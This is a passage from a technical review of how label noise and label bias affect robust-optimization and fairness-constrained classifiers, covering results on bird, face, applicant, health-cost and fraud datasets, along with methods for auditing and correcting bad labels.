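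At 30% noise, group DRO and AFR did little better than chance on the worst group of birds. The table has no row for ERM, so it doesn't show whether ERM would have lost less accuracy or finished with more. Jo and colleagues do report ERM's worst-group accuracy without noise, which was 62.6% on the birds and 47.7% on the faces. If random label flips do not raise that accuracy, group DRO would have beaten ERM on the faces at every noise level and on the birds at 10% noise. On the birds at 20% and 30% noise, either method could have been ahead.

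Group DRO gives no special weight to individual examples, but evenly spread noise can still hurt it, possibly because of how people define the groups. In the bird images, a group is a combination of label and background. If 30% of the labels are flipped and the groups are formed from the recorded labels, about 1,049 of the 3,498 landbirds on land will be recorded as waterbirds. Only about 39 waterbirds on land will still have the right label, so 96% of the recorded "waterbird on land" group will be landbirds. If group DRO then gives this group as much total weight as the "landbird on land" group, the mislabelled landbirds on land will together count almost as much as the correctly labelled ones. Even at 1% noise, nearly 40% of the recorded "waterbird on land" group would be mislabelled.

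Other studies did run ERM on the noisy data. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests ERM, CVaR and *Just Train Twice* on the bird and face datasets with a rising share of random labels. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, flipped labels in MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Without noise, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 67.9% for ERM, 72.6% for *Just Train Twice* and 76.6% for group DRO.

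Both papers plot the noisy results as curves and describe them in words. Wu and colleagues write that *Just Train Twice* performed poorly even at a low noise rate, and that their own method stayed ahead of ERM and group DRO. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports that its method clearly outperformed the others on noisy data. Oh and colleagues also observed that, on the birds and faces, 10% noise was enough to impair methods based on high loss. In all three accounts, upweighting high-loss examples works badly with noisy labels, but none states that such a method fell below ERM or gives the size of any gap.

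*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives direct evidence that, in a synthetic dataset with known wrong labels, *Just Train Twice* put its extra weight mainly on the mislabelled points.

### What predicts harm

Methods can perform very differently on the same noisy data, so the noise rate alone is a poor guide to how well a method will do. Stromberg and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on half of each dataset's validation images or comments, with randomly flipped labels. RAD and SELF are two-stage methods, and SELF keeps only the highest-loss errors. Weighting by group size sets fixed weights from group counts, without using the loss. END, from Oh and colleagues, selects examples about which the first model is uncertain.

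| Method | Birds: 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% noise | Faces: 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% noise | Comments: 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by group size | 91.6 / 90.9 / 88.3 / 84.8 | 86.7 / 84.6 / 82.7 / 82.1 | 80.3 / 80.0 / 81.6 / 79.4 |
| RAD | 91.2 / 79.3 / 50.7 / 19.5 | 83.9 / 81.8 / 0 / 0 | 81.0 / 79.3 / 77.5 / 54.4 |
| SELF | 92.8 / 7.6 / 1.4 / 0.7 | 83.5 / 60.5 / 60.0 / 60.7 | 60.6 / 59.9 / 59.9 / 60.0 |
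| END | 82.8 / 84.2 / 83.2 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 79.7 / 81.1 / 77.8 | not tested |
| kNN-RAD | 90.9 / 90.7 / 89.9 / 86.9 | 83.9 / 83.2 / 82.3 / 79.5 | 81.0 / 81.2 / 80.7 / 78.6 |

On the bird images, 30% label noise lowered accuracy by 7 points for weighting by group size, 72 for RAD and 92 for SELF. Weighting by group size had error-free information about the background or the person's gender, but that advantage alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A model with 0.7% accuracy in a two-class problem gives the opposite of the right answer on nearly every image in the group, which is what would happen if wrong labels outweighed correct ones in the retraining set.

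This comparison also has no ERM row, but SELF and RAD can be compared with the first model before retraining. Published worst-group accuracy for ERM on the clean bird images ranges from 60% to 71%. SELF fell far below that range at 10% noise, and RAD fell below it at 20%, so at those noise levels it would have been better to keep the first model than to retrain it. These results don't show whether retraining the last layer with ERM on the same noisy images would have helped.

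The decline can be sudden, so a good result at one noise rate doesn't guarantee a good result at a slightly higher one. On the face data, RAD lost two points at 10% noise and then scored 0% at 20% in all ten runs, as happens when a model puts everyone in the same class. On the comment data, it held up until 20% and then lost 23 points.

The same remedy can also score much higher in one study than in another. At 30% noise, kNN-RAD scored 86.9% on the birds in Stromberg and colleagues' tests but 68.9% in Jo and colleagues' tests. In the first study, the noise affected only the retraining data, and the underlying network had learned from clean labels. Jo and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise throughout training. END's score hardly declined with noise, but on birds with clean labels it was eight to ten points below the other methods.

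Small groups are most at risk under the counting rule for error sets, which compares the noise rate with the minority share. The two minority groups in the bird images together make up 5% of the training set. Blond men make up 0.9% in CelebA, and sentence pairs with a negation but no contradiction make up 1.7% in MultiNLI. The lowest noise level that Jo and colleagues added, 10%, is well above the shares in the bird images and CelebA. The small share in MultiNLI may help explain why *Just Train Twice* did badly there at a low noise rate.

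But reweighting can still help when the noise rate exceeds the minority share. Jo and colleagues also tested methods on telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured handwritten images, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In training, 80% of the digits have the colour associated with their label, and in testing this pattern is reversed. ERM relied on colour and scored 3.4% in the worst group. *Just Train Twice* scored 67.3% and group DRO 73.1%, close to the 75% expected from a perfect digit classifier if the test labels contain the same share of errors.

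The first model relies on colour, and its error set consists of the minority, the 20% of digits with the unusual colour. About three quarters of these digits have the correct label. The colour follows the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct, so the model's predictions differ from wrong labels no more often than from right ones. The counting rule would predict an error set made up mostly of wrong labels, because it doesn't account for whether the model whose errors determine the weights errs more often on wrong labels than on right ones.

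Label errors that do not stand out can do more damage when they fall on minority groups. In another test, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in those groups. As the share of flipped labels there rose from 10% to 60%, kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. The minority groups contain only 240 of the 4,795 training images, so flipping 60% of their labels made 3% of all labels wrong. With ten times as many errors spread evenly over the dataset, the same method had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%.

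A waterbird on land mislabelled as a landbird fits the background shortcut, so a vote among similar images is likely to confirm the wrong label. At 60% noise, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land still have the right label, and reweighting can do little to make up for so few correct minority examples. kNN-RAD fell less on the face images, from 79.4% to 63.7%, perhaps because about 550 blond men were still correctly labelled.

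POTER still reached 78.3% on the birds and 84.8% on the faces at 60% noise, but its clean reference set came from a validation set with 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training data. Many projects would lack such a validation set.

Methods that give less weight to high-loss examples have the opposite weakness, because they can discard rare examples along with mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 40% of the labels randomly corrupted and no rare classes, ERM scored 71.9%, generalised cross-entropy 75.0% and negative tilt 76.8%. They then exchanged 40% of the labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and kept only a tenth of the training images from those classes. On these rare, noisy classes, generalised cross-entropy scored 48.2%, below ERM's 52.9%. Hierarchical tilting, which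 also gives extra weight to neglected classes, reached 58.5%, and HAR reached 63.5%. Hierarchical tilting lost about three points of accuracy on the common classes, while HAR lost almost nothing there.

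## Enforcing a fairness criterion on biased labels

A fairness constraint shifts influence in response to a gap between groups in some rate, such as the share of qualified applicants the model accepts, whereas tilting, CVaR and group DRO respond to losses. Training changes the model until the gap closes. Most of these rates compare predictions with recorded labels. When the labels are biased against one group, the measured gap can differ from the real one, and training then closes the measured one. Whether this corrects the bias or makes it worse depends on the criterion and on which people have wrong labels.

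### A fair classifier measured against biased labels

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and the share who were truly qualified, called the base rate, is half in each group. In each group, a classifier accepts 400 of the 500 qualified applicants and 50 of the 500 unqualified ones, so its true-positive rate is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 0.1. But the company's reviewers recorded a random 40% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Group B therefore has 300 recorded positives and 700 recorded negatives, and 200 of those 700 were truly qualified.

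Because the errors are random, the classifier accepts 80% of these 200 people, the same rate as for other qualified applicants. That adds 160 apparent mistakes to the 50 real ones.

| Measured against recorded labels | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 45% | 45% |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Precision (share of accepted people recorded as qualified) | 89% | 53% |

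The classifier still satisfies equal opportunity, which requires the same true-positive rate in every group. The 300 recorded positives are a random sample of B's qualified applicants, so the classifier accepts the same fraction of them as of all B's qualified applicants.

Equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates. Here the measured rates differ by 20 points, although the true rates are equal. Even a classifier that accepted 80% of B's qualified applicants and none of its unqualified ones would have a measured false-positive rate of 0.23 in B. To satisfy equalised odds, the classifier must either keep B's decisions as they are and accept 150 of A's unqualified applicants instead of 50, or reject more of the qualified applicants.

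Predictive parity, which requires equal precision in both groups, does no better. Only 60% of B's qualified applicants are labeled qualified, so even a perfect classifier would have a measured precision of 60% in B, and A's measured precision would have to fall to 60% or lower to satisfy the criterion.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. It uses no labels, so the reviewers' errors cannot distort the measurement. But it makes sense as a test of equal treatment only if the true base rates are equal. If 30% of group B were qualified, the same classifier would accept 31% of B and 45% of A, a 14-point gap, even though equally qualified people would have the same chance of acceptance in both groups.

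### When the errors depend on the features

Equal opportunity still held because the reviewers' errors were random. Suppose they had still made 200 errors in group B, but not at random. They might have labelled borderline applicants as unqualified, mislabelling all 100 qualified applicants whom the classifier rejects and 100 of those it accepts. Or they might have ignored a credential that the classifier values, so that all 200 errors fell on people it accepts. The classifier's decisions are the same in every column below.

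| Measured in group B | Random errors | Errors on borderline applicants | Errors on accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Precision | 53% | 67% | 44% |

If the label errors fall on borderline applicants, the true-positive rate measured on recorded labels is 1.00 for B and 0.80 for A, so the classifier seems to favour B. Enforcing equal opportunity by changing only the decisions in B would mean rejecting 60 of its 300 recorded positives, all of them qualified. B's true-positive rate measured on actual qualifications would then fall from 0.80 to 0.68, which would add to the reviewers' bias. If the errors fall on accepted applicants instead, the classifier wrongly appears to favour A, and training would lower the standard for B or raise it for A.

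Equalised odds gives the wrong answer in all three columns. Demographic parity gives the right one, but it sets only how many people the model accepts, and the model still learns whom to accept from the recorded labels. Random errors reduce every B applicant's chance of a positive label by the same proportion, so they don't change how those applicants rank. Errors that depend on the features can change the ranking, and the model may then accept the wrong B applicants.

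### Recovering the best classifier

Equal opportunity can sometimes correct for random label errors as well as tolerate them. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a model in which group A has accurate labels and each positive label in group B turns negative with probability ν. In this model, each group has its own best classifier, and the two classifiers accept the same share of people and disagree with the true labels at the same rate η, with these disagreements spread evenly.

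Consider the people in B whom the best classifier would accept. A fraction (1 − η)(1 − ν) of them have positive recorded labels. If η is 20% and ν is 40%, that is 48%, so ERM makes fewer errors on the recorded labels by rejecting everyone in B. Equal opportunity makes this costly. Rejecting all of B gives it a true-positive rate of zero, so the classifier would have to reject all of A's qualified applicants too, and A's labels are accurate. The best classifier itself satisfies the constraint, for the reason given above. If B makes up a fraction r of the population, training therefore finds it when

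(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The first term reflects the increase in error from rejecting everyone in A. The second does the same for B, and is negative when rejecting everyone in B lowers the error measured on the biased labels. With the numbers above, the condition holds as long as B makes up less than about 94% of the population. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, it holds for any flip rate below 100%.

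Blum and Stangl show that equalised odds cannot recover the best classifier from such labels. If η is zero, the best classifier for A has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, and no classifier for B can match both on the recorded labels.

They also reject demographic parity, but in the case they work through, half of B's positive examples are missing from the data. The best classifier then accepts a third of the remaining B applicants instead of half, which violates demographic parity. Flipping labels doesn't remove any applicants, so when flipped labels are the only fault, the best classifier accepts equal shares of both groups. The model then implies that demographic parity succeeds under the same condition as equal opportunity.

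Reweighting by group and recorded label also works if the labels are the only problem. In the applicant example, multiplying the weight of B's recorded positives by 700/300 gives them the same total weight as B's recorded negatives, as is already true in group A.

This remedy can fail when examples are also missing. Suppose group B has 1,200 members, of whom 300 are qualified. If 600 of the 900 unqualified members never enter the data and reviewers mislabel 150 of the qualified ones, the dataset has 150 positives among 600 records. This 25% positive rate matches the share of qualified people in the full group, so the reweighting changes nothing. But only half of the qualified people have positive labels, so accepting them doesn't lower the training error that ERM minimizes. Enforcing equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier here if group A is large enough.

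These theorems assume unlimited data, equal base rates and random flips, and they are not accompanied by experiments. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal-opportunity result to any data distribution and any class of classifiers. The extension requires that the most accurate classifier in the class be fair and meet a robustness condition, and that the amount of bias stay within certain limits.

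### Weights that assume fair true labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, explain the bias differently. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion and that the labelers tried to be accurate. The recorded label probabilities are then as close to the true ones as a given amount of unfairness allows. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another.

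Under this assumption, the true probabilities equal the recorded ones multiplied by an exponential factor and rescaled. For demographic parity with one protected group, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same constant for everyone in the group, so suitable weights can cancel it. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of examples.

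Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the method searches for them. It trains a classifier, measures how far its predictions are from meeting the fairness criterion, adjusts the weights and trains again. If the classifier accepts too few people from a group, the method raises the weights on that group's recorded positives and lowers the weights on its recorded negatives.

Under Jiang and Nachum's assumption, biased reviewers err mainly on uncertain cases, much like the reviewers in the borderline example, rather than flipping labels at random. Suppose the bias lowers a 50% chance of a positive label to 30%. Under their assumption, the same bias would lower a 95% chance to 89%, while random flipping would lower it to 57%. The assumption that the true labels are fair matters more. If someone chooses demographic parity and the base rates really differ, the weights will counteract labels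 that were right.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets. On Adult, census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset of community crime rates, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011 and the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates were measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a model that predicts the true labels should disagree with them more often, so a higher error rate could reflect either successful correction or lost accuracy.

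Their test with known errors is more informative. They took handwritten digits, changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Clean labels | 97.9% |
| Biased labels, no constraint | 88.2% |
| Biased labels, outputs adjusted afterwards | 89.8% |
| Biased labels, constraint enforced through penalties | 94.1% |
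| Biased labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.2% |

The weighting removed about two thirds of the unconstrained model's errors, so in this case changing the objective reduced the harm from bad labels. But the method relied on outside information. The constraint required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, which is the true rate, although about 28% of the training labels were "2".

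### Different error rates in different groups

Label noise can also run in both directions, at rates that differ between groups. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, proved that enforcing equal opportunity can then make a classifier useless. They consider two groups that are identical except that one has clean labels and the other has symmetric noise. In the noisy group, some recorded positives are really negatives, which any useful classifier accepts at a lower rate than real positives. Its measured true-positive rate is therefore lower in that group. If the same rule must serve both groups, the measured rates can match exactly only when the classifier accepts real positives and real negatives at the same rate.

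They checked this on the Adult dataset by flipping 30% of the women's labels and leaving the men's alone. They then trained one classifier without a constraint and one that had to have equal true-positive rates for women and men.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| True-positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
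| False-positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |

This is amplification in the sense that the constrained classifier was less accurate for both groups. Accuracy for men fell by more than seven points, even though their labels were clean. The true-positive rates moved closer together, but only because the classifier became much worse at identifying negatives.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the unfairness that remains when a classifier satisfies equalised odds on noisy labels. They write that the hidden gap in true-positive rates equals the difference between the measured true-positive and false-positive rates, multiplied by the difference in the groups' flip rates for positives. The derivation assumes that the true label gives no further information about the prediction once the recorded label is known. This assumption fails when flips are random. In the applicant example,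 the classifier accepts 80% of B's mislabelled qualified applicants and 10% of its unqualified ones, although all have the same recorded label.

Their conversion would give B a true-positive rate of 0.60 instead of the actual 0.80. With random one-way flips, enforcing equalised odds on the noisy labels leaves the real true-positive rates equal and the real false-positive rates unequal, but the formula implies the reverse. The broader warning still holds, because matching rates on noisy labels does not guarantee that the real rates match.

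Wang and colleagues propose two corrections that use each group's flip rates. The first, a surrogate loss, adjusts the loss on each recorded label so that its expected value equals the loss on the true label. The second, a group-weighted peer loss, compares the loss on an example with the loss on randomly paired features and labels from the same group, and requires less knowledge of the flip rates. The study tests both methods with true and estimated flip rates, and the table shows the results for estimated rates, which are what a practitioner would have. Violation is the largest gap between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates on clean test data. COMPAS, the reoffending dataset described earlier, is divided into four groups here.

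| Dataset | Ordinary equalised odds: violation / accuracy | Surrogate loss: violation / accuracy | Peer loss: violation / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.4 / 76.0 | 1.7 / 75.1 |
| COMPAS, arrests | 12.9 / 53.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 1.4 / 57.6 |
| German credit | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 | 1.6 / 70.5 |

Both corrections greatly reduced unfairness on Adult and COMPAS. On German credit, which has only 1,000 records, the surrogate loss made unfairness four times worse. The injected noise was severe. Among men in Adult, 55% of positive labels and 35% of negative labels were wrong. The comparison omits an unconstrained model, so it cannot show whether ordinary equalised odds did more harm than ERM.

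Correcting labels that need no correction can also make a model less fair and less accurate. When Wang and colleagues applied their methods to Adult without adding noise, the fairness violation rose from 0.5 points to 3.5 with the surrogate loss and 3.8 with the peer loss. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and 81.2%, respectively. Adult's original labels may contain errors, but the test measured fairness and accuracy against those labels.

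### Deliberate corruption

The results so far concern errors with some regular pattern. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider the worst case, in which an adversary can replace a randomly chosen fraction α of the examples with anything. They prove that for some learning problems no method can guarantee a classifier that is close to the best in both accuracy and fairness, however much data it has. To prove this, they construct two populations that look identical after corruption but require different classifiers, so any method must fail on at least one.

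For demographic parity, when α is small relative to the minority's share m of the population, the corruption can add at least α/(1 − α) to the error rate and at least

α ÷ [2m(1 − m)(1 − α)]

to the gap in acceptance rates, with a probability of at least one half. With 1% corruption, the extra error is about one percentage point whatever the size of the minority. The extra gap in acceptance rates is about 6 points for a minority of 10% and 26 points for a minority of 2%. A similar result holds for equal opportunity, where the vulnerable quantity is the share of the population made up of *positive* minority members.

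The harm need not reduce accuracy. In another theorem by Konstantinov and Lampert, the method returns a classifier with the best possible accuracy, but its acceptance gap grows by at least α/(2m). That is 5 percentage points when 1% of the data is corrupted and the minority group makes up 10% of the population. They also show that two simple fairness-aware methods achieve losses of the same order as these limits, so a better algorithm could improve only the constants on such problems.

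Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) replied with a less pessimistic result in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the classifier replace its usual decision for a person with a random one, with a probability that can differ by group. Small adjustments of this kind can satisfy a constraint on the corrupted data without replacing the whole classifier. The table gives the order of the resulting loss of accuracy on clean data.

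| Constraint | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | α |
| Demographic parity | α |
| Equal opportunity | √α |
| Equalised odds | constant |
| Predictive parity | constant |

These are growth rates with unspecified multipliers. If every multiplier were one, 1% corruption would reduce accuracy by 1 point under demographic parity and 10 points under equal opportunity. Compared with unconstrained training, demographic parity need not worsen the rate at which accuracy loss grows with corruption, but equal opportunity can. A "constant" loss does not shrink towards zero as corruption becomes rarer, provided that the smaller group can be correspondingly small.

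Equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on labels as well as decisions. Randomizing some decisions can easily raise or lower a group's acceptance rate. A true-positive rate close to 100% is harder to adjust, because lowering it by the right amount would require knowing which examples are corrupt. It may be easier to change the decisions for everyone else. For random one-way errors, equal opportunity was the better-supported choice, so the type of corruption can reverse the ranking of criteria.

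Blum and colleagues describe the accuracy loss in Konstantinov and Lampert's earlier work as constant, but Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems give an accuracy loss of order α, alongside a fairness gap that can be much larger. The main guarantee in Blum and colleagues' reply is also narrower, because it requires the classifier to be accurate on clean data but fair only on the *corrupted* data.

### Correcting labels with fairness in mind

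One can try to repair the labels before training instead of constraining the model. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2024) first trains an ensemble of classifiers on the noisy labels and ranks the examples by how strongly the ensemble contradicts their labels. Starting with the strongest contradictions, it flips a label only if this brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. It stops when the shares are close enough, when it reaches a set number of flips, or when the remaining contradictions are too weak.

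They tested it on bank account applications from people aged 50 or over and people under 50. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. They shuffled the ages to make the true fraud rates equal, then flipped labels in the older group only. OBNC is the original method without the fairness condition, and Massaging is an older relabelling method that also considers group membership. The first row of the table is calculated from the size of the older group, which is roughly half of the data. The other rows are averages over 50 random settings of each method, with noise in both classes.

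| Share of labels correct | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | about 97.5% | about 95% | about 90% |
| OBNC | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| Massaging | 97.4% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Fair-OBNC | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.3% |

Fair-OBNC was the best of the three, but it reduced the number of wrong labels by only about a sixth to a quarter. OBNC changed about 27% of labels on average and so introduced far more errors than it fixed.

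The overall figures also don't show the damage to labels in the rare class, fraud. At the three noise levels, the noise had mislabelled 5%, 10% and 20% of the real frauds in the older group. After Fair-OBNC's corrections, 24%, 31% and 40% were mislabelled. The noise had given the older group too many fraud labels, and the method removed many correct ones while reducing the total. It also added false fraud labels to the younger group, whose labels had been clean. At 20% noise, these false labels outnumbered the group's real frauds by about three to one.

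Models trained on the corrected labels nevertheless came closer to demographic parity. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure parity by dividing the lower group's rate of fraud predictions by the higher group's. This ratio was on average 150% higher than with training on the noisy labels, while the share of frauds detected fell slightly. Resampling the data to equalise the groups' shares of positive labels, without changing any labels, gave comparable fairness. Massaging reduced the ratio to zero at every noise level.

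*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025), tested on the same dataset, adds evidence from similar examples. The method connects each application to its ten nearest neighbours and scores it for correction by how much its label disagrees with theirs, how uncertain a model is about it, and how much flipping the label would improve demographic parity. Disagreement with neighbours has the most weight. The uncertainty term is an odd choice, since Oh and colleagues found that wrong labels were no more common than average among the examples their linear model was most uncertain about.

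Sulaiman and Roy measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent application higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. At 5%, 10% and 20% noise, models trained on GFLC's labels reached 0.874, 0.843 and 0.799, compared with 0.813, 0.783 and 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. The comparison favours GFLC somewhat, because they report GFLC at one chosen setting but average Fair-OBNC over 50 random settings. They give no AUC for a model trained on the uncorrected labels, so it is unclear how much either method improved on those labels.

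In both studies, the true fraud rates were equal by construction, so bringing the recorded rates closer together also brought them closer to the truth. If older applicants actually committed fraud more often, the same procedures would flip correct labels to remove the difference.

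## Auditing the data before choosing an objective

Most of these remedies for bad labels suit a particular fault, so auditors should look for the faults before anyone picks an objective. They first establish what the label records and who or what produced it. Independent reviewers then relabel a random sample to measure how often the labels are wrong, and some of the highest-loss examples to see what kinds of examples a reweighted objective would favour.

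### What the label records

A label can accurately record the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and health systems treat a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically become candidates for the programme.

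The cost labels were accurate, and the cost predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and White patients' $34,059. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

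Checking the labels against the insurance claims would have found nothing wrong. Tilting or group DRO wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the model would still have learned to predict cost. Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
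|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

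The audit should begin with a written description of which event creates a label, who decides the label and under what instructions, and why the label might differ from the quantity of interest more in one group than in another. Recording which annotator, site or tool produced each label also helps. If four annotators receive cases at random, and three each approve half of the group B cases while the fourth approves 30%, the fourth annotator's labels need checking.

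An auditor sometimes has no definition to check a label against. RVL-CDIP is a widely used set of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Its creators sorted them into 16 categories, such as letter and memo, but published no criteria for the categories. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to write criteria before they could decide which labels were wrong.

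### A random sample from each group and class

Larson and Leach then reviewed the whole collection and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so the overall figure is a poor estimate of the rate for any one category.

Few projects can review everything, but a random sample is enough to estimate an error rate. The reviewers should work from written criteria without seeing the recorded label. Ideally two people judge each example and a third settles their disagreements. If a share p of n sampled labels turns out to be wrong, the 95% margin of error is approximately

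1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

With 20 wrong labels out of 200, p is 10% and the margin is 4.2 points, so the true rate probably lies between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If 200 examples contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For the bird images, that is above the 1.2% noise rate beyond which wrong labels outnumber waterbirds on land in an error set.

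A difference in error rates between two groups is harder to measure than a single rate. With 200 examples from each group and error rates near 10%, the difference has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Samples of this size can distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 25%, but not 10% from 14%.

Reviewers need a separate sample for each combination of group and recorded label, because a single random sample would include too few examples from the small ones. Of 200 bird images drawn at random from the training set, only two or three would show a waterbird on land. The set has just 56 such images, so it makes sense to check them all. The error rate for the whole dataset is then the average of the rates for each combination, weighted by its share of the data.

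These samples measure the share of recorded labels that are wrong, which differs from the share of truly qualified or unqualified people who were mislabeled. In the earlier applicant example, the company recorded 300 members of group B as qualified, all correctly, and 700 as unqualified. An independent check of 200 of those 700 should find about 57 wrong labels, or 29%. Across all 700, that is 200 qualified people recorded as unqualified. Group B therefore has 500 qualified members, and 40% of them have the wrong label. Corrections that use flip rates, such as Wang and colleagues' surrogate loss, require the 40% and would give wrong results with the 29%.

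The relabelled random sample can also serve as a clean reference set for later tuning and testing, as long as it stays out of the training data. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated biased labels in mammography and found that the model's performance in different subgroups depended notably on whether its decision threshold was set using an unbiased validation set.

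### The highest-loss examples

The random sample shows how many labels are wrong, but reviewers need a sample of the highest-loss examples to estimate how much weight those labels would get. Someone considering CVaR with alpha at 10%, for instance, could have 200 examples from the highest-loss tenth of the data relabelled. The share with wrong labels estimates how much of CVaR's weight would fall on errors, at least for a model like the one that produced the losses. It is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset, which is normally much lower.

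The reviewers sort the examples into three categories. In the bird images, a landbird recorded as a waterbird is *wrong*, a bird too blurred for the reviewers to agree on is *ambiguous*, and a clearly visible waterbird on land is *valid but rare*. Reviewers can correct wrong labels immediately. Many ambiguous cases may mean that the criteria are too vague. In the earlier example with 10% label noise and a 5% minority, a sample of 200 from the error set would contain about 136 wrong labels and 64 valid minority examples, which is a strong reason not to give the whole set extra weight.

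The losses used in an audit should come from early in training, before the model has fitted the wrong labels, or from a model trained without the examples under review. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10N, the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. In its worst set of labels, 40.2% are wrong. By the end of training, the networks predicted at least 99% of the wrong labels, so flagging every label that disagreed with the prediction found at most 1% of the errors. The loss still separated wrong labels from right ones to some extent, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The loss separated them much better after two epochs.

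### Flagging errors automatically

Software can search the whole dataset for suspicious labels and give reviewers a shorter list to check. The best-known method is confident learning, a five-step procedure that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*.

1. Split the data into parts, usually four. Train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeat until every example has predicted probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
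2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples with that recorded label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the presumed true class. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the example. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
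4. Count the examples for each pair of recorded and presumed classes, and scale the counts to match the number of examples with each recorded label. This gives an estimated error rate for each pair.
5. Rank the flagged examples by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the best alternative, and review or remove them.

The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose they are 90% for landbirds and 60% for waterbirds. The method flags an image labelled "landbird" that has a 65% probability of showing a waterbird, but not an image labelled "waterbird" that has an 80% probability of showing a landbird, because 80% is below the landbird threshold.

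Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning flags every wrong label and no correct ones if the errors in the predicted probabilities stay within certain limits and the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. The second assumption fails when error rates differ between groups or when annotators make more mistakes on borderline cases.

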